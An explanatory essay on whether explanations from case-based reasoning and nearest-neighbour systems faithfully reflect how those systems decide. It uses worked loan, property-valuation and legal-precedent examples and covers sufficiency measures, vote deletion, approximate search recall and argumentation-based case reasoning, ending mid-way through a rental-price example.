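# Faithfulness of explanations from case-based and analogical reasoning systems

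## What would make an explanation by past cases faithful?

A case-based reasoning (CBR) system solves a new problem by finding similar past problems and reusing their answers. AI researchers have worked on CBR since the early 1980s, partly to understand how people reason from memory. Each stored problem, with its answer, is called a case, and the full collection is the case base. CBR systems have a reputation for being explainable because they can show users the past cases behind a new answer. Such an explanation is faithful if the cases show the user how the system actually reached that answer.

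*Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994), an early survey of the field, describes a financial consultant who remembers a company in similar trouble to the current applicant and recommends refusing the loan. If a program made this decision instead, the bank might respond to a refused firm by sending it the record of an earlier applicant that was also refused. The bank would then be claiming, at least, that the program used this record. The firm would probably also infer that the program chose the record for a similarity a banker would care about, and that the refusal followed from it. Any of this could be false even if the record is genuine.

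Aamodt and Plaza's medical example includes the same condition. A physician recalls a patient from two weeks ago and reuses that diagnosis, on the assumption that the important symptoms prompted the memory and not, say, the patient's hair colour.

Makers of these systems have long counted the ability to show past cases as a selling point. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, argued that neural networks could not explain their decisions and that rule-based systems could only cite rules that a user might not understand or accept, whereas a CBR system could present actual prior cases as "compelling support" for its conclusions. Users may well find such cases compelling, but a compelling explanation can still misdescribe how the program reached its conclusion.

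### How a case-based system reaches an answer

Aamodt and Plaza divide case-based reasoning into four steps. The system first *retrieves* the most similar case or cases. It then *reuses* them, which means copying the old answer in simple classification and adapting it to fit the new problem in harder tasks. In the *revise* step, someone tests the proposed answer by trying it in the real world, asking an expert or running a simulation, and repairs it if it fails. Finally, the system *retains* what is worth keeping, often by storing the solved problem as a new case. The case base therefore changes with use, and an explanation that cites a case holds for the case base as it stood when the system gave its answer. Any step can also use general knowledge, such as a model of anatomy or a set of rules, and then the answer depends partly on something outside the cases.

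Retrieval depends on a similarity measure, the function that scores how alike two cases are. López de Mántaras, McSherry and colleagues, in *Retrieval, reuse, revision, and retention in case-based reasoning*, describe the common version. Each case is a list of attributes with values, the system scores the match on each attribute separately, and the overall similarity is a weighted average of those scores:

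similarity = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, with weights that add up to 1.

An expert or a user may choose the weights, or a learning procedure may set them, and changing them can reverse a decision. Suppose the bank's program compares firms on debt, years in business and trade, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An old refused case matches the applicant at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on these attributes, and an old approved case at 0.6, 0.5 and 1.0. The refused case scores 0.73 and the approved one 0.65, so the program retrieves the refusal. If the weights on debt and trade are swapped, the scores become 0.52 and 0.77, and the program approves the loan. The firm receives a copy of the old record, which doesn't show the weights or the scores.

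The example uses a single retrieved case. Many systems retrieve the *k* most similar cases, and the k-nearest-neighbour rule (kNN) then takes a vote among their answers.

Related systems use an analogical proportion, a relation between four items of the form "a is to b as c is to d", written a:b::c:d. If the proportion holds for the known attributes of three past cases and the new case, the system infers that it also holds for their answers and solves for the new case's answer. This is called analogical inference.

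### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, wrote about programs that process language, but their two central terms apply to any system. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the prediction. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the program's actual reasoning.

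Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that nobody can test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to help users make better decisions. They imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the explanations that look better and so do better at their task, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the program computed its answer.

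A test of faithfulness also shouldn't require the prediction to be correct, because an explanation of a wrong prediction can be entirely faithful. If a diagnostic program retrieved the physician's earlier patient because of hair colour, a faithful explanation would show this. That explanation would convince nobody, but the hospital needs it to find the fault, which a more persuasive list of matching symptoms would hide.

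Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation usually approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the two differ. They prefer to ask *how* faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

Case-based systems seem to be an exception to that argument. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, applied to a model that did not compute its prediction that way, so we should expect some mismatch between the two. An explanation is faithful by construction when it consists of the items from which the system computed its prediction. A retrieved case seems to qualify, because the program used the case itself and not an approximation of it. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want this checked, because they treat inherent interpretability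 as a claim until someone has proven it. Several researchers made such a claim about attention, the weights with which a neural network combines the parts of its input, and later experiments cast doubt on it.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness from causal faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness requires that the explanation reflect how the model decided. Causal faithfulness also requires that the prediction depend on the explanation, which is possible only if the explanation comes first. The distinction was meant for the written reasoning of language models, but retrieved cases also come before the prediction, so it suggests a test for them too. With a single retrieved case, the test would be to change the answer stored in that case, leave everything else alone, and see whether the prediction changes.

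Measuring faithfulness is harder, and for lenders this is a practical problem. A US creditor that refuses a loan must notify the applicant of the principal reasons. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) interpret the rules as requiring reasons that reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. They examined three existing measures. The first keeps only the parts of the input that the explanation singles out and checks whether the model's score holds up. The second deletes those parts and checks whether the score drops. The third compares the score changes that the explanation implies with those that perturbing the input produces. Any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

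Shanklin and colleagues think that more careful measurement would not remove the disagreement, because "accurately reflects the model" leaves choices open, including what the explanation claims about the model. Their analysis covers explanations that score or select attributes, not retrieved cases. Still, settling what an explanation claims before choosing how to test it seems right for cases too.

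*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that an explanation is faithful if reading it helps people predict the model's answers to similar inputs. The test compares how often observers correctly guess the model's answer to a nearby variant of a question with and without the explanation. This standard is demanding for the bank, because a true report of which record the program retrieved may give an observer very little idea of what it would do with the next firm.

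### Complete and sufficient explanations

One might want an explanation to be complete or sufficient as well as true. A *complete* explanation shows every case, weight and rule used in the computation. An explanation is *sufficient* if every input it fits receives the same prediction.

*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) defines sufficiency for attributes exactly. Take an input x and a subset X of its attributes. X is a sufficient reason for the prediction if every input that agrees with x on X falls into the same class as x. The goal is to find the smallest such subset. In the loan example, if the program refuses every firm with this applicant's level of debt and years in business, whatever its trade, then those two attributes are a sufficient reason.

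Such a reason mentions no past case, and a reader could rely on it without knowing that the program compares cases. A complete explanation would let a patient reader recompute the decision, but it may run to thousands of records. Siegel and colleagues point out that an explanation that repeats the whole input includes every factor that mattered but is useless, because a good explanation must also leave out what did not matter. A bank that sent an applicant its entire case base would have the same problem.

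Strict sufficiency is a lot to ask of most systems. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, measure how nearly a system achieves it. Write f(x) for the prediction on input x and e(x) for the explanation that the system gives, and draw other inputs x′ from the population on which the system will work. Their two measures are:

- **Consistency**: the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ receives the same explanation as x.
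- **Sufficiency**: the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that the explanation of x also applies to x′, whatever explanation x′ itself receives.

Averaging over all x gives a score for the whole system. Their example is a program that names the landscape in a photograph and explains the answer "savannah" with "contains a zebra". Measuring consistency uses only the photographs that the program explained by a zebra, while measuring sufficiency uses every photograph containing a zebra, including those that the program explained by a baobab tree.

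Consistency and sufficiency differed when Dasgupta and colleagues used Anchors, a post-hoc method that produces short rules, to explain the predictions of a model trained on census records. The model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and for one 38-year-old farm worker it predicted the lower income. Anchors gave the same rule for 2,364 test records, and the model predicted the lower income for all of them, so consistency was 1.0. But the rule's conditions held for 7,438 records, and only 7,049 of those received that prediction, so sufficiency was 0.95. A rule with more conditions reached a sufficiency of 0.98 (1,655 of 1,690) but covered far fewer people.

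To apply this to past cases, we have to decide when a stored case "applies" to a new problem. Suppose one refused case is the nearest case for 40 applicants, and the program copies its answer to all of them. Consistency is 40 out of 40. If the case applies only to applicants for whom it is the nearest, sufficiency is perfect too, but a reader cannot check who those applicants are without access to the other stored cases. Dasgupta and colleagues offer a second reading that is easier to check, in which a case applies to everything within a fixed distance of it. If the 40 applicants and 10 others lie within that distance, but the program approves the 10 because an approved case is closer to them, sufficiency drops to 40 out of 50, or 0.8.

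The estimates are reliable only when explanations recur. When Dasgupta and colleagues explained verdicts on film reviews by highlighting every word of the review, no explanation appeared twice, so the estimated scores were 0.0 although the definitions imply 1.0. Systems that show several cases at once could have the same problem, because a case base of 1,000 allows about 166 million different sets of three. The scores also depend on the population they are measured on. When the census data was split into two halves with different mixes, the consistency of each of four explanation methods differed between the halves.

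A more serious reservation is that both measures concern only outcomes. Suppose every construction firm among the bank's applicants is deep in debt, and the program looks only at debt. "The applicant is a construction firm" would then score a perfect 1.0 for sufficiency as an explanation of refusals, even though it misdescribes how the program decided. High scores are good evidence that a reader can use an explanation to predict the system's decisions within that population, but faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense also requires evidence about how the system reaches those decisions.

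### Three questions about the process

The process behind a case-based prediction has separate parts, and someone can report one of them truthfully while leaving the others dark. Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, note that one could explain a CBR result by the retrieved case, by the reason the system retrieved it, or by the way the system adapted it. For the refused firm these become three questions:

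1. Which cases did the program use?
2. Why did those cases count as similar?
3. How did their answers become the prediction?

The old record in the envelope shows only which case the program used. The firm would need the weights on debt, years in business and trade to learn why the program chose that record. It would also need the rule for copying, voting or adapting, which explains how an old refusal led to a new one.

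Research has covered some parts of case-based systems more than others. Of the sixteen projects that Gates and Leake sorted, ten explained a final answer that had not been adapted, three explained the retrieval, two explained the adaptation, and one explained how the system chose which questions to ask as it ran. Only five had been studied with human subjects, and none of those five used data from a system that adapts its cases.

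## Does a nearest-neighbour prediction explain itself?

The k-nearest-neighbour rule is the best candidate for a system that explains itself. It predicts by counting the answers of stored cases, without adapting them or using a trained model. When the attributes are readable, such as a firm's debt or years in business, a user can inspect the same records the program used. Su, Li and Lease (2023) argue in *Wrapper Boxes* that the classifier must have consulted every case in such an explanation, so the explanation can lose faithfulness only if someone chooses to show fewer cases than the classifier used.

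Explanations that list the nearest neighbours correctly identify which cases contributed to the prediction. Whether a reader can work out the prediction from those cases depends on how the system combines their votes.

### The vote

For a new problem x, the program finds the k closest stored cases. Write dᵢ for the distance from x to case i, and yᵢ for the label of that case, meaning its stored answer. In the equal vote, each class c receives

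votes(c) = the number of the k cases with yᵢ = c,

and the class with the most votes wins. In the distance-weighted vote, closer cases count for more. A common choice is to weight each case by the inverse of its distance:

score(c) = the sum of 1/dᵢ over those of the k cases with yᵢ = c.

Suppose the bank from the loan example sets k = 5 and measures distance as one minus similarity. The label A marks an old firm that got its loan, and B marks one that did not. These are the records closest to a new applicant:

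| Rank | Distance | Label | Weight (1/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | A | 10.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | B | 5.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | B | 4.00 |
| 4 | 0.30 | B | 3.33 |
| 5 | 0.50 | A | 2.00 |
| 6 (no vote) | 0.60 | A | 1.67 |

B wins the equal vote by 3 to 2 and the weighted vote by 12.33 to 12, so the program refuses the loan either way. With the same five records, it would have approved the loan if k were 1, because the applicant's closest match is a firm that got its loan. It would also have approved if its designer had weighted each case by 1/d² instead of 1/d, because the scores would then be 104 for A and about 52 for B.

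If we delete the record at distance 0.20, the sixth record moves into the vote and A wins by 3 to 2, or by 13.67 to 7.33 with weights. Deleting either of the other two refusals also flips the decision, but deleting one of the approvals does not. This is good evidence that the prediction depended on the three refusals, and it gives the firm specific records to contest. If the bank had entered the record at 0.20 by mistake, the firm would get its loan once the mistake was corrected.

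Su and colleagues turned this kind of deletion into a procedure that removes cases with the predicted label, nearest first, until the prediction changes, and then shrinks the removed set while the prediction stays changed. Deleting one case is enough for the bank's applicant, but the typical set contained 211 cases for one of the two text collections in their experiments and about 78 for the other. A firm could hardly contest a refusal that depends on 200 records by disputing them one at a time.

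Deleting one case at a time can also miss cases that contributed to a prediction but were not necessary for it. If all five neighbours had been refusals, deleting any one of them would not have changed the outcome, although the program counted all five.

### What a reader can check

Anyone who has the five neighbours, their labels and the rule "majority of five" can recompute the equal vote. The prediction follows logically from this information, which is not true of most explanations of computer decisions. To recompute the weighted vote, the reader also needs the distances and the weighting formula. That vote is 12.33 to 12, so even rounding the distances could change the result.

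Both calculations assume that no other stored case is closer than the fifth. If the bank holds 100,000 records, this assumption covers 99,995 firms that the applicant never sees, and one overlooked record among them could reverse the decision. Nothing in the list supports the assumption, so the applicant has to trust the bank's search or get access to the whole case base.

A complete list of the neighbours can also leave out a case that helps settle the vote. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, note that only two cases settle the vote when there are two classes, k is odd and all votes count equally. The winner is the class whose q-th closest case is nearer to the query, where q = (k+1)/2 is the number of votes needed to win. Here q is 3, the third-closest refusal lies at 0.30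 and the third-closest approval at 0.60, so the refusals win. The losing class can have at most q − 1 cases among the k neighbours, so its q-th case is always outside the list. The record at 0.60 therefore had no vote, but it shows how far the applicant was from an approval.

Ties also need a rule. If a refusal and an approval tie for fifth-closest case, the list depends on which one the program includes. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* uses an "optimistic" convention, under which the answer is positive if any permissible choice of the k closest cases has a positive majority. The convention is harmless as long as the reader knows about it.

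### Cases consulted and cases shown

A letter can list five records, but a program may predict better with 200. Su and colleagues write n for the number of cases the program consults and m for the number the user sees, and they describe a trade-off between accuracy, faithfulness and simplicity. If the program consults 200 cases and the user sees all 200, the explanation is complete but few people will read it. If the user sees only ten of the 200, the prediction is just as accurate and the explanation is simple, but it leaves out 190 of the votes. The designer could also set k to ten and show all ten, which makes the explanation simple and complete but may reduce accuracy. The size of that loss varies, and Su and colleagues saw only small differences in accuracy over the narrow range of k they tried, so a designer should measure it before deciding to hide cases.

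Su and colleagues score faithfulness by completeness, so every hidden case counts against an explanation. That seems too strict as a general rule, because a report about only ten of 200 voters can still be true. How much it misleads depends on what the reader infers about the other 190.

In the bank's example, with m = 1, the applicant would receive a refusal together with the record of a firm that got its loan. Su and colleagues foresee this mismatch and suggest that it may be more intuitive to show the nearest cases whose majority agrees with the prediction. The bank would then send the record of the refused firm at 0.20. The program did use that record, but the applicant would naturally take it for the closest match, which was actually an approval. Sending the three refusals and no approvals would be worse, since a vote of 3 to 2 would look unanimous.

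Su and colleagues also say that the cases shown should be representative of all the cases consulted, which conflicts with choosing them for their agreement with the outcome. In the example, the three nearest records (one approval and two refusals) happen to satisfy both demands. When no small selection satisfies both, the bank could still state that three of the five closest firms were refusals and that the closest was an approval. A count like this takes almost no time to read and removes most of the false impression.

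### Which attributes mattered

A firm that has seen all five records may still wonder what in its own application led to the refusal. The neighbours do not show this, because each resembles the applicant in many respects at once and the reader has to guess which of them brought it close. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* contrasts this "data perspective" with a "feature perspective", which concerns the attributes of the query itself. Guessing gets harder as the number of attributes grows. In the paper's example, a program with k = 1 classifies an image of a handwritten 4 by its nearest neighbour, which is another 4. Each image has 784 pixels, and the neighbour does not show which of them kept the program from classifying the image as a 9. Changing 13 particular pixels would have changed the classification to 9.

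Those 13 pixels come from a *counterfactual explanation*, an altered input that receives a different prediction, preferably as close to the original as possible. The paper also covers *abductive explanations*. Each one is a sufficient reason, a set of attributes whose values guarantee the prediction. A sufficient reason is *minimal* if removing any attribute would break that guarantee, and *minimum* if no other sufficient reason has fewer attributes.

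A small example from the paper, adapted to the bank, shows the difference. Each firm has three yes/no attributes: a guarantor, its own premises and a profit. The case base holds one firm for each of the eight possible combinations. The bank approved those that had a profit and at least one of the other two, and refused the rest. A new applicant has none of the three. With k = 1, its nearest case is an identical firm that the bank refused, which doesn't explain the refusal. But "no profit" is a sufficient reason, and so is "no guarantor and no premises". Both are minimal, but only "no profit" is minimum. The nearest counterfactual changes two attributes, giving the firm a profit and either a guarantor or premises.

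For k = 1 and yes/no attributes, a program can easily check a proposed reason. It takes each stored case of the opposite class, copies the applicant's values onto the attributes in the reason, and classifies the result. The reason holds if every altered case gets the same decision as the applicant. To test "no profit", the program removes the profit from the three approved firms. The bank's rule then refuses all three, so the reason holds. To find a minimal reason, the program starts from the full application and drops attributes one at a time for as long as the check succeeds.

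Such methods do not always exist. The difficulty depends on the distance and on k, as the results proved in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* show:

| Task (for a fixed odd k) | Straight-line distance | Sum of absolute differences, or number of differing yes/no attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Find the nearest counterfactual | fast | hard |
| Check a sufficient reason, k = 1 | fast | fast |
| Check a sufficient reason, k ≥ 3 | fast | hard |
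| Find a minimum sufficient reason | hard | hard |

"Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the data. "Hard" means that the task is at least as difficult as the NP-complete problems or their complements, which swap the yes and no answers. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every input for any of these problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

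Straight-line distance is easier because the points equally far from two stored cases form a flat surface, so "closer to this case than to that one" is a linear inequality. The inputs that receive a given prediction therefore form a collection of flat-sided regions, and standard optimisation methods can find the nearest point of each. With a sum of absolute differences, the boundary between two cases bends and this approach no longer works. Even with straight-line distance, the number of regions grows rapidly with k, and the paper gives strong evidence that no method can avoid this growth for counterfactuals.

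Many CBR systems measure similarity with a weighted average, which tends to make it computationally hard to check whether a given set of attributes was enough to determine a prediction. If each attribute's score drops in proportion to the difference in values, one minus the average is a weighted sum of absolute differences. A bank using such a system with k = 5 can list the five neighbours at once, but it has no method guaranteed to verify quickly whether debt and years in business alone were enough for the refusal.

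These results describe the worst case, and explanations may be easier to compute on real data. In preliminary experiments limited to k = 1, general-purpose solvers on a laptop computed explanations in under two minutes for collections with hundreds of attributes and thousands of cases. It is still unclear whether larger values of k are equally manageable in practice.

An exact sufficient reason is true of the classifier itself. But it must hold for every conceivable input, including firms that could never exist, so it may need more attributes than it would if it covered only real applicants. The measures of Dasgupta and colleagues count only inputs that occur, so fewer attributes can be enough.

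Bley and colleagues give each attribute a score instead. They first rewrite the equal vote with straight-line distance as a small neural network with exactly the same decision boundary. For each pair of cases from opposite classes, one unit computes the difference between the query's squared distances to the two cases. Two further layers pick out the pair that decides the vote, made up of the q-th closest case in each class. If the distances in the bank's table were straight-line distances, the output would be 0.60² − 0.30² = 0.27 in favour of refusal. A squared straight-line distance is a sum over attributes, so this 0.27 can be divided into one part for each attribute.

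Their method goes beyond this exact division. It spreads the credit over a band of cases around the deciding pair, holds those shares constant while it assigns credit to the attributes, and measures each attribute against an adjustable reference point. These choices make the scores smoother, but the same prediction can receive different attribute scores under different settings. Bley and colleagues tested the scores by removing attributes in order of supposed importance and recording how soon the prediction flipped. Their method did better overall than general-purpose methods such as SHAP, which estimates importance by running a model many times on altered inputs. It needed only about as much computation as two ordinary predictions. However, this is a deletion test, and Shanklin and colleagues found that deletion can rank two explanations in the opposite order from other measures. The scores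 are useful evidence about which attributes mattered, but they lack the guarantee that comes with the list of neighbours.

### When the search is approximate

The discussion so far assumes that the program finds the true nearest cases. To guarantee this, it must generally compare the query with every stored case, which is easy with a few thousand records but takes a lot of computation with hundreds of millions. Large systems therefore use approximate search. Some methods group the cases into clusters and search only the most promising ones. Others, including the popular HNSW method, link each case to some of its neighbours and follow these links towards the query. Either way, the system doesn't compare the query with most of the stored cases, so it may miss some of the true nearest neighbours.

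The standard measure of success is *recall*, the share of the true k nearest cases that the search returns. Suppose the bank's search misses the record at 0.20 and returns the one at 0.60 instead. Recall is 4 out of 5, and the program approves the loan, just as it did when somebody deleted the record. An explanation that lists the five records is still faithful, because those five decided the vote, but it becomes false if the bank calls them the five most similar firms. As Loh and Lee (2026) point out in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, sorting the results again by exact distance would not expose the error, because the missing record is not among them.

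Engineers usually tune a search until its *average* recall reaches a target such as 0.99. Loh and Lee tuned several methods this way, with k = 100, and then looked at individual queries. Between 5% and 19% of ordinary queries fell below 0.99, meaning the search missed at least two of the hundred true neighbours. When the queries differed in kind from the stored data and there was no log of past queries to tune on, between 51% and 99.6% fell below it. *Towards Robustness* (2025) proposes a measure that would reveal such failures, the share of queries that reach the minimum recall the application needs for each query.

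A case-based system that retains solved problems has a further difficulty, because its case base keeps changing. Loh and Lee updated one tuned collection five times, replacing a tenth of the data each time. With a common clustering method, the share of queries with recall below 0.99 rose from 13.5% to 22.3%. Recall measured at installation is therefore weak evidence about a decision made a year later.

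Missed neighbours do not always change the answer. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, argue that the harm is smaller than recall suggests, since a search can miss a true neighbour and return another case that is almost as close. They recommend a measure based on distance, which divides the distance of each returned case by that of the true neighbour of the same rank, averages these ratios over the k ranks, and takes the inverse, so that 1 is perfect. When they artificially lowered recall from 1.0 to 0.4 on four collections of labelled images, the number of the 100 returned images with the same label as the query barely changed.

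This result is more reassuring about predictions than about explanations. At a recall of 0.4, other images replace sixty of the hundred true neighbours, so a user who asks for the evidence sees a largely different set of cases behind the same answer. The result also comes from votes among a hundred cases. A vote of 3 to 2 has much less room for error, and in the bank's example one missed neighbour was enough to change the outcome, although the distance measure was still 0.79. Loh and Lee found more sensitivity when they tallied the tags of the returned items. The five most frequent tags differed from the exact result for up to 27% of queries, though a top-five list changes more easily than a single winning class.

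Methods that search by following links between stored cases have weak worst-case guarantees. Indyk and Xu (2023), in *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, built simple two-dimensional collections on which DiskANN, a widely used method of this kind, could take a number of steps equal to a tenth of the collection's size before reaching any of the query's five nearest neighbours. Daliri, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues (2026), in *On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Vector Search*, proved that no standard method that follows links greedily can guarantee even a roughly nearest case without, on some collections, doing work proportional to the collection's size.

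Their proof uses points at right angles to one another, each farther from the origin than the last. Every point then has the same closest neighbour, the same second-closest, and so on, so the walk visits the points in the same order whatever the query. Real collections rarely look like this, and Indyk and Xu stress that these methods often work very well. They advise checking the quality of the answers on each new collection, which is particularly important for a bank that intends to explain its decisions by "the most similar firms".

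A search can offer a guarantee for each individual query, but it is slower. An older technique, locality-sensitive hashing, sorts cases into buckets so that close ones tend to share a bucket, and it finds a roughly nearest case with high probability on any collection. Loh and Lee's method limits the probability that recall for any given query falls below a chosen level. It applies a random rotation to the data, stores a very short code for each case, and uses the codes to rule out cases that are too far away. It also tests cases outside the promising clusters this way, so it can bound the chance that a true neighbour has been missed. The guarantee holds as long as nobody chooses queries or updates with knowledge of the rotation. In 4,176,000 trials on unchanging collections, recall fell below the chosen level 45 times. A single query took about 2.5 times as long as with HNSW tuned to an average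 recall of 0.99. With such a search, the bank could tell an applicant how likely the list is to be missing a closer firm.

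## What must be shown when the answer is adapted or argued from past cases?

A list of neighbours and votes can account for a whole prediction when the program only copies or counts stored answers. Other case-based systems change the old answer to fit the new problem. An estate agent's program might value a 70 m² flat by retrieving the most similar past sale, a 60 m² flat that sold for 300,000, and adding 4,000 for each extra square metre. The valuation is 340,000, although no stored flat sold for that price. The retrieved case accounts for 300,000 of this and the per-metre rule for the other 40,000.

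An owner who sees only the old sale cannot reconstruct this. The old flat cost 5,000 per square metre, so the owner may well multiply 70 by 5,000 and expect 350,000. The sale is real and the program did use it, but it is consistent with both figures.

### Three ways to adapt an answer

The most transparent kind of adaptation uses rules that a person wrote. The program lists the differences between the retrieved case and the new problem, finds a rule for each difference, and applies the rules to the old answer. A complete trace includes the case, the differences, the rules and the order in which the program applied them, because the order can change the answer. Suppose the 70 m² flat also has a balcony, which adds 10,000, and is on the ground floor, which takes 10% off. Starting from 340,000, the program gets 315,000 if it adds the balcony first and 316,000 if it takes off the 10% first.

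Such a trace also shows how much of the answer came from the case. For a 150 m² flat, the program would start from the same 300,000 and add 360,000, so the rule would supply more than half of the valuation. If all the past sales fit the formula 60,000 + 4,000 × size, as the 60 m² flat does, the program would reach the same figure whichever sale it started from.

A program can also learn its rules from the case base by pairing up cases and comparing the differences in their attributes with the differences in their answers. Suppose the agent's records include flats of 45 and 55 m² that sold for 240,000 and 278,000, and flats of 85 and 95 m² that sold for 400,000 and 442,000. The smaller pair gives 3,800 per square metre and the larger pair 4,200, and the program averages these to get 4,000. Five sales now contribute to the valuation, though the program retrieved only one. If the 95 m² flat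 is deleted, the larger pair is lost, so the rule drops to 3,800 and the valuation to 338,000.

A complete trace must therefore list the pairs behind each learned rule and show how the program combined them. It should also include the other attributes of those flats. If the 95 m² flat had just been renovated, the program may have attributed the renovation's effect on price to floor space. But a thousand cases form 499,500 pairs, and a rule learned from many of them may depend on too many sales for an owner to read.

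A neural network can replace the rules. Its designers train it on the same kind of pairs to predict the correction to the old price from the attributes of both flats. The sum 300,000 + 40,000 still describes the last step exactly, but the program no longer contains a rule of 4,000 per square metre, and every training pair may have influenced the 40,000. A complete trace would have to include the network's weights, which would let a computer reproduce the correction but would not give the owner a reason for it. To explain the 40,000, the agent would need a post-hoc method, as with any other network.

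It is also less certain here that the valuation depends on the old price of 300,000. A network that receives this price as an input can learn to value the new flat directly and output whatever correction leads to that value. Changing only the stored price would reveal this. Under the written rule, raising the stored price by 20,000 raises the valuation by 20,000. If the network's valuation stays at 340,000, the old sale had no influence on it, even if the program displays the record prominently.

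### Tracing an adapted case

Gates and Leake separate two purposes of an explanation. *Transparency* means understanding how the system produced its answer, and *justification* means understanding why the answer is a good one. The old sale may help to justify 340,000 to a buyer, but transparency requires showing the rule as well. Gates and Leake suggest highlighting what is likely to puzzle the user. The system should explain the retrieval if the relevance of the old case is unclear, and the adaptation if the case looks apt but the new answer does not.

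The two projects in the survey that explained adaptation both used adaptation paths, which show each change made to the old solution. One, from 1990, described the paths in text. The other, from 2008, adapted treatment decisions for breast cancer and annotated every step. None of the survey's human studies involved adaptation, so it is unclear whether users can follow such a path.

Gates and Leake also raise the issue of *provenance*, the record of where a case came from. A system that retains its solutions will store the 70 m² flat at 340,000, and may later retrieve it to value a 75 m² flat at 360,000. The explanation "a similar flat, 340,000" then presents the program's own estimate as if it were a sale price. If the rule was wrong, that estimate already contains an error, and applying the rule again adds to it. A complete trace has to lead back to the actual sale of the 60 m² flat.

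Gates and Leake observe that most explanation components cannot tell a user who has noticed a failure why the process failed. A trace that separates the case from the rule would help. If comparable 70 m² flats keep selling for 320,000, the agent can check whether the clerk recorded the old sale wrongly or the rule adds too much. Gates and Leake also want automatic tests of explanations, as a cheaper step before studies with people. For adaptation, one test would be for a second program to recompute the answer from the trace alone. If it gets a different figure, something is missing from the trace.

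### When a precedent forces the outcome

In legal reasoning, a court that decided for one plaintiff should also decide for another whose case is at least as strong in every respect. This is reasoning *a fortiori*, "with all the more reason". It needs a list of *factors*, which are relevant facts that each favour one side, but no similarity score.

Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, illustrate the idea with disputes over the misuse of trade secrets:

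| | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | defendant deceived the plaintiff; plaintiff took security measures | information obtainable elsewhere; plaintiff disclosed it to outsiders | plaintiff |
| Case 2 | defendant bribed an employee | information obtainable elsewhere; plaintiff disclosed it to outsiders | defendant |
| New dispute | defendant bribed an employee; plaintiff took security measures | product can be reverse-engineered; plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | ? |

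A past case *forces* its outcome on a new dispute under two conditions. The new dispute must have every factor that favoured the winner of the past case, and it must have no factor favouring the loser that the past case lacked. In symbols, let P⁺ and P⁻ be the past case's factors for and against its outcome, and N⁺ and N⁻ the new dispute's factors for and against that same outcome. The past case forces the outcome if

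P⁺ ⊆ N⁺ and N⁻ ⊆ P⁻.

Under Case 1, a plaintiff who took security measures, suffered both deception and bribery, and never disclosed the secret must therefore win. The same test works for graded attributes. If the old plaintiff won despite telling 20 outsiders, a new plaintiff who told only 10 has a stronger position.

A system that decided only in this way could give an unusually good explanation. A lawyer could verify that the conditions hold from the record of one case and a list of which side each factor favours, without knowing the distance to any other stored case. The explanation would also be sufficient in the strict sense, because every dispute that meets the two conditions gets the same outcome, as long as the case base is *consistent*. A case base is inconsistent if one case received an outcome and another case, at least as strong for that outcome, was decided the other way.

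Prakken and Ratsma point out that the guarantee depends on a strong assumption that each factor favours the same side whatever the other facts are. The test for graded attributes also cannot handle attributes such as blood pressure, where both low and high values can be signs of disease.

It also leaves many problems undecided. Case 1 doesn't force a win for the plaintiff in the new dispute, which lacks the deception and adds the possibility of reverse engineering. Case 2 doesn't force a win for the defendant, because in the new dispute the plaintiff took security measures and nobody could obtain the information elsewhere. A program that has to answer anyway needs another way to reason from these cases.

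### Cases that attack one another

Čyras, Satoh and Toni (2016), in *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation*, study a method that always gives an answer. AA-CBR, short for abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning, handles yes/no questions and treats every past case as an argument for its own answer. It works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a *default outcome*, and the program adds an argument for it that has no factors at all.
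2. One case *attacks* another if it has the opposite answer and all of the other's factors plus at least one more. If several cases in a chain could attack, only the one with the fewest extra factors does. Cases can attack the default argument in the same way.
3. The new problem attacks every past case that has a factor the new problem lacks.
4. The program accepts all arguments that nothing attacks and rejects the ones they attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers it has all rejected, and continues until nothing changes. The accepted arguments form the *grounded extension*.
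5. If the default argument is in the grounded extension, the program gives the default outcome, and otherwise the opposite.

In Čyras and colleagues' example, Bob hopes to rent out a room for £800 to £900 a month. The room is small and en-suite, in an open-plan flat with a gym in the building. The default outcome is that this rent is reasonable. The case base contains a small room that rented for less than Bob's range and two small rooms that rented within it, one en-suite and the other in an open-plan flat.

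The small room attacks the default because it has one more factor and the opposite answer. The en-suite room and the open-plan room attack the small room. Nothing attacks these two, since Bob's room has all their factors. The program accepts them, rejects the small room and so accepts the default, concluding that the rent is reasonable.

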